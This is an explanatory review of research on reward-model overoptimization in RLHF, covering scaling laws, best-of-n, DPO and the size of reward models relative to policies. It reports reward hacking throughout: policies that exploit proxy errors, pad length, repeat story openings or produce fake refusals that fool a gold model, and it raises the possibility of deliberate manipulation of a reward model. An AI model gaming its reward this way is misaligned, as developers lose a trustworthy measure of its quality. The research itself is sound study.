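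Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives an upper bound on the KL divergence, not its exact value. For example, if a policy can only answer yes or no, with equal probability, the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the policy's most likely answer. Long answers usually have tiny probabilities, so the formula should be accurate for long-form generation.

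Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This is more convincing than if they had fitted the formula to all the data.

KL divergences aren't comparable between the two methods, though. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. Some of the policy's changes add to the divergence without affecting the reward. Coste and colleagues took best-of-n to about 8.4 nats, while their PPO plots extend to 150.

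### What a larger proxy and more labels change

With the policy and the data held fixed, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count, so going from 150 to 300 million parameters helps about as much as going from 1.5 to 3 billion. α also changed smoothly with size for best-of-n, but it hardly changed for reinforcement learning, so a larger proxy helped there almost entirely by making the peak later and higher.

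Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, with both normally distributed and averaging zero. Then

expected gold score = proxy score × (variance of gold) / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score. This kind of error lowers α but can't make the gold score fall. The gold score falls only if errors grow as the policy's answers become less like the training data, as with the earlier classifier that counts words. Gao et al. attribute β mostly to these growing errors. They find that β shrinks as reward models get larger, and read this as a sign that larger reward models are more robust on unfamiliar text.

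More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, although the coefficients varied less regularly with data than with model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Repeating the data didn't help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.684, close to the 0.693 that guessing gives, while one pass over 8,000 brought it to 0.655.

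That threshold isn't universal. The encoder that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on 1,000 expert-edited paragraphs reached 74% accuracy on pairs of literary texts. Writing quality is a narrower subject than the mix of instructions in InstructGPT's prompts, and expert edits may also be a more consistent signal. Gao and colleagues expected the threshold to be lower for larger proxies. They didn't find this, but they mention conflicting results from other work inside OpenAI.

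Coste and colleagues also used a gold model in their ensemble experiments, and they reproduced the main trends with open proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They found it hard to see any overoptimization in best-of-n, even with 12,500 answers per prompt, unless they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

Choosing a reward model by its test loss is risky. Coste and colleagues trained several 44-million-parameter proxies on the same data with different random seeds, and the one with the highest loss didn't overoptimize, while some with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss are equally robust, whatever their sizes. The smooth curves describe averages, and a single reward model can be much better or worse than its size suggests.

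Spreading the labels over the course of training may help more than collecting them all at the start. If a developer divides a run into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh answers before each one, the second formula gains an extra term:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

At the original peak, the gain without retraining equals βd, so two stages would multiply it by 1 + log 2, or 1.69. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining, also with a gold model. Overoptimization diminished from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

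### How far more comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the attainable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

They derive it from a simplified model in which every possible answer has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a share p of all these answers relevant. The gain over the starting policy can then be at most

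σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

K limits the gain in reward however much data there is. The starting policy has no information about the rewards, so its answers are average. To do better, it has to shift probability toward answers that are rare among its own outputs, and the required KL divergence grows with the square of the improvement. A budget of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2σ, and a gain of 4σ requires at least 8 nats.

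The limit set by M holds however far the policy moves. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can at most pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log N) above the average, which grows very slowly with N. Aouad and colleagues also give a method for choosing comparisons that comes within a constant factor of the bound, so the growth rate is right for this model.

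Suppose the KL budget is generous and data is the limit. Going from 100,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons then multiplies the attainable gain by

√(log 1,000,000 / log 100,000) = √(13.8 / 11.5) ≈ 1.10

Increasing the data from 100,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the bound by about 10% and justifies only about 2.3 more nats of optimization. At the prices in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the extra 900,000 labels would cost $54,000 from GPT-4 and about $600,000 from people. The gain is a little larger for smaller datasets, at about 15% from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons. It is also larger if few of the comparisons are relevant to each prompt. With p at 0.01, going from 100,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the bound by 14%.

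To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 decoders with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. The training data came from 1,000 user prompts from a public chatbot arena, with 300 pairs of answers for each. They trained ten proxies of each size, on datasets ranging from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest average gold reward.

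The table shows how much of the variation in this peak each formula explains when the labels contain no noise. A value of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Peak reward grows with | 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The square root of the logarithm fit well, but for the smallest proxy the plain logarithm fit about equally well. When label noise reversed about a third of the preferences, the plain logarithm fit slightly better at this size. For the two larger proxies without noise, statistical tests favored the square root, with fits of 0.989 and 0.972. It is safe to conclude that returns diminish at a roughly logarithmic rate. The 10% figure is derived from the simplified law rather than measured, since the fitted curves also include a free constant.

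The theory explains less than its good fit suggests. In the simplified model, a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. But the proxies improved answers to test prompts that were all new, because a pretrained network generalizes from its training text. Aouad and colleagues use p as a rough stand-in for this generalization, and nobody knows the value of p for a real dataset.

They also increased M only by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts. The improvement may therefore come mostly from the wider range of prompts. If so, collecting more comparisons for the same prompts would help less than the law predicts.

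Finally, the bound levels off but never turns down. The proof assumes that the proxy score equals the expected gold reward given the comparisons. Such a proxy doesn't systematically overestimate the gold reward, so optimizing it harder can't lower the expected gold reward. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must come from differences between real networks and this ideal, such as giving high scores to text unlike their training data. A developer could therefore reduce overoptimization without new labels by making the reward model less prone to overestimating, which is the purpose of the ensembles described earlier.

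### Training without a separate reward model

DPO, IPO and SLiC train the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether these methods still overoptimize when summarizing Reddit posts. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward.

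The policies still overoptimized. As the KL divergence grew, the share of their summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the original summaries in the dataset rose and then fell. Policies with a loose KL constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately, and answer length explained more of its learned preferences than it did for the larger models.

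The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. So the evidence for a hump is much stronger than the evidence for either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a small example. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the dataset contains two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of compared answers change relative to each other. A policy that splits its probability equally between the first two answers minimizes the loss, but so does one that always gives the third, which no one has rated. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so the loss doesn't stop the policy from drifting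 toward unrated text.

IPO was the least prone to overoptimization in these experiments, but its policy had declined the most when PairRM supplied the preferences. The safest training method evidently depends on the source of the preferences and on the method's settings.

### Larger reward models in ordinary training

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) splits human comparisons into two halves. One half trained the reward model that guided the policy, and the other trained a second reward model to check the result. The two models' scores diverged as they rose, but diverged less when the reward models were larger, up to 52 billion parameters. The check isn't conclusive, because two models trained in the same way may share errors.

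*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares policies trained against reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest reward model led to the highest Arena-Hard scores after correction for style. With the smallest, much of the improvement disappeared under this correction because the policy had mainly learned to write longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with the largest. Accuracy on competition mathematics problems was also about 3% higher with the largest reward model than with the smallest, while results on code differed by less than 1%.

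These results, from reward models larger than any encoder, support the trend that Gao and colleagues found. They also suggest that a reward model with 7 billion parameters can still be misled by a cue as simple as length, so a developer shouldn't expect one with 400 million to avoid the problem.

### What a gold model leaves out

The synthetic set-up measures only how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so it misses any gap between the gold model and people's judgments. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and the riddle illustrates it. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, though most people would consider "A sponge" the better answer.

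In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on Reddit votes for short stories and used it as the gold standard. They trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on its labels, then used the smaller judges' preferences to train policies. Larger judges generally led to better policies. For judges that gave verdicts without reasoning, the fitted trend was a gain of 136 Elo points in the policy for each doubling of the judge's size. By the usual Elo formula, a policy with that lead should win about 69% of comparisons.

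But in one of the best-rated policies, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. The gold model compared one pair of stories at a time, so it couldn't penalize repetition across prompts.

The gold model's design may also have influenced the results. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on fixed test pairs, but in seven of eight comparisons the gold model gave a higher rating to the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge. The gold model doesn't reason either, and it belongs to the same model family. When a different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from two of these settings, it preferred the story from the non-reasoning judge's policy 42 times, which is indistinguishable from chance. Raychev and colleagues describe their main finding as conditional on this gold model.

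Overoptimization can also go unnoticed when the reward model used to check for it comes from the same pretraining run as the one being optimized. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed within each size. They then trained five reward models from each version. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one of them picked the best of several answers, other reward models from the same pretraining run rated its picks higher than reward models from different runs did. Two reward models from different runs picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

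This gap didn't disappear in the larger models. If changing only the seed matters this much, a gold model that shares its pretraining with the proxy will probably miss many of the proxy's errors. The GPT-3 reward models that Gao and colleagues used are closely related, so their curves may make overoptimization look milder than it is and show it starting too late. This is less of a problem in the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, because the gold model and the proxies come from different families.

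Gao and colleagues also warn that their scaling laws may not hold once a policy can deliberately manipulate its reward model, which they thought their own models were too weak to do. The fake refusals that Liu, Yu and colleagues found fooled the gold model too, so the gold score kept rising instead of peaking and then falling.

### Do the curves apply to encoders?

The general shape of overoptimization is probably the same for encoder reward models. It appears with several training methods and model families, and with proxy reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, a range that includes every encoder discussed here. It is explained by a learned score becoming less reliable as text moves away from the training data, which applies whether a network reads text in one direction or both.

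An encoder with 150 million parameters may not have the same β coefficient as a decoder of that size. The Ettin encoders are strong at classification, which might make them more robust than their size suggests, but their weaker factual recall might make them easier to exploit. Pretraining has also changed a lot since GPT-3, so even a new decoder might not follow the old trend.

The T5 reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained are the most similar to encoders in this literature, since half of a T5 network reads text in both directions. Increasing their size from 220 million to 3 billion parameters raised accuracy from 65.8% to 71.4% on pairs of summaries and from 66.7% to 69.2% on pairs of chatbot answers. These gains are modest for a fourteenfold increase in size, but they are gains in accuracy on fixed pairs, and a larger reward model's main advantage in the curves is its behaviour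 on unfamiliar text.

PrefBERT is also harder to compare with these curves because it receives a reference answer, which none of the proxies behind them had. The reference gives it new information with every prompt, so the number of labels in its training set may limit it less than the data law implies. But its peak also depends on the quality of the references, and neither formula has a term for that.

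Answer length also matters, because the KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token. If training shifts the policy by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the total is 2 nats for an answer of 200 tokens and 20 nats for one of 2,000. Coste and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, and Aouad and colleagues limited them to 1,024. A developer training a policy to write long reports therefore can't use these experiments to set a safe number of nats, and still needs a separate evaluator to find the peak.

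## Does it matter that the reward model is smaller than the policy?

In the encoder experiments, no policy has more than about 20 times as many parameters as its reward model. A 70-billion-parameter policy trained against a 150-million-parameter encoder would have more than 460 times as many. Larger reward models generally resist overoptimization better, but this doesn't show whether the gap in capacity between the policy and the reward model itself does harm. A small encoder might be too weak for any policy, or it might work well for a small policy and fail only with a much larger one.

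### The case for a small scorer

InstructGPT is the best-known example of a policy trained with a smaller reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models for all their policies, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters, about 29 times as many. Labelers preferred the largest policy's answers 85% of the time over those of the original GPT-3, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Some of the improvement came from fine-tuning on human-written answers, but reinforcement learning against the smaller reward model added to it.

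A much smaller reward model can therefore improve a policy. We don't know whether a larger one would have done better, because they never trained a policy against one. They chose the smaller size to save compute and because larger reward models were unstable, which made them less suitable as the value function. The value function is another network, initialized from the reward model, that PPO uses to predict the reward while an answer is still incomplete. Many current runs use GRPO, which has no value function, so this concern doesn't apply to them. The precedent is also weak evidence for encoders, because a 6-billion-parameter reward model is 40 times the size of PrefBERT.

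The theoretical argument for a smaller reward model is that judging an answer can be easier than writing one. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why it helps to train a reward model when one could train the policy directly on the preference data. A reward model can't add information to the data and may lose some. The explanation they found most support for was a gap between generation and verification. On some problems, a relatively simple reward model can recognize a good answer, and its simplicity makes it easy to learn from the data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that score well under that reward model.

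Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, describe what makes the policy's task harder. A reward model sees the finished answer and has to score it once. A policy chooses one token at a time, and the ideal policy weights each token by how well the rest of the answer is likely to turn out. If a token ends the answer, its value q is simply the reward. Otherwise,

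q(token) = β × log(average of e^(q(next token)/β)), over next tokens drawn from the starting model

where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. Suppose that β is 1, a good ending earns a reward of 2 and a bad one earns 0. After the opening word A, the starting model reaches a good ending 10% of the time, and after B it does so 50% of the time. The reward model only has to recognize a good ending. The ideal policy also has to reflect the values of the two openings, which are log(0.1 × e² + 0.9), or 0.49, for A and log(0.5 × e² + 0.5), or 1.43, for B. It should therefore make B about 2.6 times as likely, relative to A, as it was in the starting model. In a 1,000-word essay, the policy has to make a choice like this at every word.

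Shi and colleagues conclude that small reward models sometimes work acceptably because a policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to be too small for its task. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, a paper on training policies to imitate demonstrations, includes an experiment from outside language modeling that fits this conclusion.

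In a 2025 paper, halving the width of a small reward network or removing one of its two layers reduced the policy's results by only 1% to 1.5%, while shrinking the policy network reduced them substantially.

Only some judgments about long-form writing are easier than the writing itself. A scorer can detect that an essay ignores the question or stops halfway without being able to write a better one. But to detect a wrong treaty date, it needs the correct date, just as the writer does.

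### Parameters, knowledge and readable length

The argument for small scorers fails if the scorer can't represent what makes an answer good. If it gives two answers the same score because it can't distinguish them, GRPO gets no signal to favor the better one. Shi and colleagues prove that in this situation, reinforcement learning can produce a worse policy than DPO, even with unlimited preference data, because DPO trains the policy directly on the preferences instead of through a weak reward model.

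They also tested this with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They weakened the reward model by freezing everything except its last block and scoring layer. Reinforcement learning against it did worse than an online version of DPO. When they instead used a perfect reward model and froze half of the policy's blocks, reinforcement learning did better. The weak reward model had about as many parameters as the policy, so comparing their sizes would not have shown that most of the reward model's parameters couldn't adapt to the task.

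The number of parameters limits how complicated a judgment a network can compute, but it poorly predicts how well the network judges. *Nemotron-Cascade* compares 14-billion-parameter reward models trained on preference data. One built on Qwen2.5 scored 93.2 on RewardBench, while one built on the newer Qwen3 scored 91.7 in its ordinary mode and 46.4 in its reasoning mode.

A model's knowledge tends to grow with its number of parameters, but a developer can also supply some of that knowledge in a reference answer or a source passage.

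A reward model is also limited by how much text it can accept, and adding parameters doesn't raise that limit. Both sizes of ModernBERT accept up to 8,192 tokens, while the policies in *Nemotron-Cascade* could write up to 12,000 tokens per response. Their reward model normally received only the final answer, but it received the whole response if the policy never finished reasoning. ModernBERT would have to drop almost a third of the longest of these unfinished responses.

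### Larger policies against the same reward model

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not overoptimize a given reward model sooner than a smaller one, although they had expected it to. This is evidence that the capacity gap isn't harmful in itself. They optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, so the larger policy was 500 times the size of the reward model. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies. The difference between proxy and gold scores, which indicates how far a policy has exploited the proxy, was also nearly the same. They saw similar results with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

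The larger policy gained less from optimization. It started with a higher gold score, so it had less to learn from the same reward model. It also moved away from its initial policy more slowly than the smaller one did, as measured by KL divergence after a given number of training steps.

This is the best evidence that a large size ratio isn't dangerous by itself, but Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart, which they list as a limitation. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the same as the larger policy, so it may have missed some of that policy's better answers or subtler exploits.

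In a later study of larger policies, *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained GLM policies with 9 to 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on tests of mathematics, coding and science fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. They suspect that errors in the reward model hold back the larger policies. But the gain also shrank as policies grew when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, as many as the largest policy, so the reward model's smaller size can't be the whole explanation. Larger policies probably also had less room to improve on these tests.

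The two studies suggest that a developer who keeps the same reward model but moves to a stronger policy should expect a smaller improvement, though neither shows larger policies getting worse.

### Judges and policies of many sizes

In their creative-writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues varied the sizes of both the policy (from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters) and the judge. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for every prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. They then used an online version of DPO to train the policy to favor the preferred story.

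Judges larger than the policy still helped. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against answer-only judges, which give a verdict without reasoning first. Each rating is the average over the run's five best snapshots.

| Judge | Size relative to the policy | Gold Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Equal | 1467 |
| 8 billion | Twice as large | 1513 |
| 14 billion | 3.5 times as large | 1630 |

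By the usual Elo formula, the policy trained with the largest judge should win about 72% of comparisons against the one trained with the smallest. The trend does not change noticeably when the judge and the policy are the same size. The pattern was less regular with reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge produced a slightly better policy than the 14-billion-parameter one.

Raychev and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean judging is harder than writing. Their results also suggest that extra parameters can help more in the policy than in the judge. With answer-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 1645, while the reverse scored 1513. With reasoning judges, the pairing with the larger judge did better, 1488 to 1402.

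### When the policy outgrows a reasoning judge

The same experiments give the strongest sign that larger policies exploit a judge's errors sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies' gold ratings peaked near the end of the run, which lasted about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy's gold rating peaked near step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy's near step 130. After its peak, the 4-billion-parameter policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501 by step 460, while the rating from its own judge kept rising.

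With the size of the answer-only judge held fixed, larger policies reached higher ratings. The 8-billion-parameter policy, which was twice the size of its judge, got its highest rating around step 450 and may not have peaked yet.

The next table compares the two kinds of judge, both with 4 billion parameters. A positive number means the policy trained with the answer-only judge had the higher peak.

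| Policy | Lead with the answer-only judge, in Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The reasoning judge did worse relative to the answer-only judges as the policy grew. The answer-only judges had lower static accuracy but won seven of eight pairings, and the one exception was with the smallest policy. Accuracy was also misleading between versions of the same reasoning judge, since one saved at 79.2% accuracy was more useful for training a policy than a later one at 82.3%.

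This result is only tentative evidence for encoders, which also give a verdict without reasoning, because the ranking depends on a gold judge that answers without reasoning too. The second check, by a different Qwen3 model, was inconclusive at both judge sizes it covered. The gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but that is little evidence that it is reliable on stories that a policy has optimized.

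The comparison doesn't isolate reasoning either. Raychev and colleagues trained the answer-only judges on correct verdicts and the reasoning judges with GRPO. They also report one policy run per setting. The policy that opened nearly all its stories with the same line also had an answer-only judge.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who located the peak by KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues located it by training step, and their KL records are too heavily processed to show whether the larger policy had moved further by step 130. The training methods and tasks also differ.

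### Equal size is no protection

The 7-billion-parameter reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade*, which encouraged longer answers, was the same size as the policy trained against it. It scored 92.0 on RewardBench, only about three points below the 72-billion-parameter model's 95.2. But style influenced its scores more, and this mattered more in training than the small gap on RewardBench would suggest.

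The developers could make the smaller reward model more usable. With a KL penalty alone, training remained stable for 350 steps. It lasted 550 steps once they averaged the loss within each answer first, so that long answers didn't count for more. Adding a limit on extreme rewards extended it to 950:

limited reward = tanh((reward − group average) / group standard deviation)

The limit reduces the influence of an answer 2.5 standard deviations above the average from 2.5 times to about 1.3 times that of an answer one standard deviation above it. With these changes, the policy's Arena-Hard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8, or from 43.1 to 45.8 after correction for style. Training with the 72-billion-parameter reward model was stable without any of these changes.

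They also took the policy's prompts from the reward model's training data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or made it collapse. They left out mathematics because the reward model was less reliable there than a program that checks the answer, and including mathematics in an early experiment lowered accuracy on competition problems by 2%. Both precautions require almost no extra compute, and they make even more sense for an encoder, which is probably competent over a narrower range.

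Hou and colleagues found that a larger reward model clearly helped only on some tasks. They trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with PPO against reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. The averages below cover two mathematics tests and one test each of science, coding and general knowledge.

| Reward model | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 50.7 | 50.7 |
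| 9 billion | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion | 53.5 | 53.6 |

The larger reward model did better on the reasoning tests, but sampling more answers closed half of the gap in average score. On AlignBench, a test of general alignment with human preferences, the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have overfitted noise in the preference data. In mathematics and coding, the labels record whether an answer is correct, so there is less noise to overfit.

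The evidence is mixed on whether small reward models are better for long-form writing. Long-form writing is more like AlignBench, where small reward models did better, than like mathematics. But *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that larger ones did better on Arena-Hard, which also tests open-ended answers. The two projects used different preference data, and the quality of that data may determine whether a larger reward model learns better judgment or just more of the annotators' inconsistencies. A developer with noisy labels could gain more from cleaning them than from using a larger reward model.

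### What this implies for an encoder with 150 million parameters

The ratio of policy size to reward model size is a poor predictor of reward hacking. Gao and colleagues saw no extra overoptimization when they raised the ratio from 100 to 500, and *Nemotron-Cascade* describes reward hacking at a ratio of 1. The reward model's ability seems to matter more. An encoder that can't distinguish sound arguments from unsound ones can't reward a policy for soundness, whatever the policy's size.

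Policy size still matters indirectly. A strong policy makes few of the obvious mistakes that a small encoder can recognize, and the remaining differences between its answers may depend on facts or reasoning that the encoder can't assess. A 150-million-parameter encoder is therefore a more reasonable choice for training a weak policy, or for correcting a narrow fault it can detect well, than for making the last improvements to a capable policy.

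The results also favor encoders with 400 million parameters over smaller ones, since the extra compute per answer is so small.

The drop in policy quality from using a 150-million-parameter encoder is much harder to estimate. In the experiments by Raychev and colleagues, each halving of an answer-only judge's size lowered the policy's rating by about 136 Elo points on the fitted trend. Going from their smallest judge, with 600 million parameters, to one with 150 million is two halvings, so the rating would fall by 272 points and the policy would win only about 17% of comparisons with the one trained by the 600-million-parameter judge. But the trend comes from only eight answer-only runs, all with judges larger than 150 million parameters, and it describes decoders that compare stories without a reference. An encoder's different pretraining, or a good reference answer, could make the drop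 much smaller.

Results from reward models about the size of a small encoder are less discouraging, but they come from an easier task. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) trained decoder policies with 70 to 410 million parameters against reward models built from the same small models. They found that policies improved when the starting model was fluent and the reward model could separate good text from bad, and they argue that these two conditions matter more than parameter count. However, they made the bad examples by cutting texts short, shuffling sentences or pairing a prompt with the wrong text. A reward model can learn to spot these flaws without learning to compare two competent essays. The experiments also had no large size gap between the policy and the reward model.

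The extrapolation is least well supported for today's strongest policies. Among the studies covered here, only Gao and colleagues tested policies hundreds of times larger than their reward models, and they used GPT-3 models. Hou and colleagues trained policies of up to 200 billion parameters, but never against a reward model with fewer than 9 billion. A current policy with hundreds of billions of parameters might find exploits that the smaller policies did not, and the available results give no way to estimate how soon.
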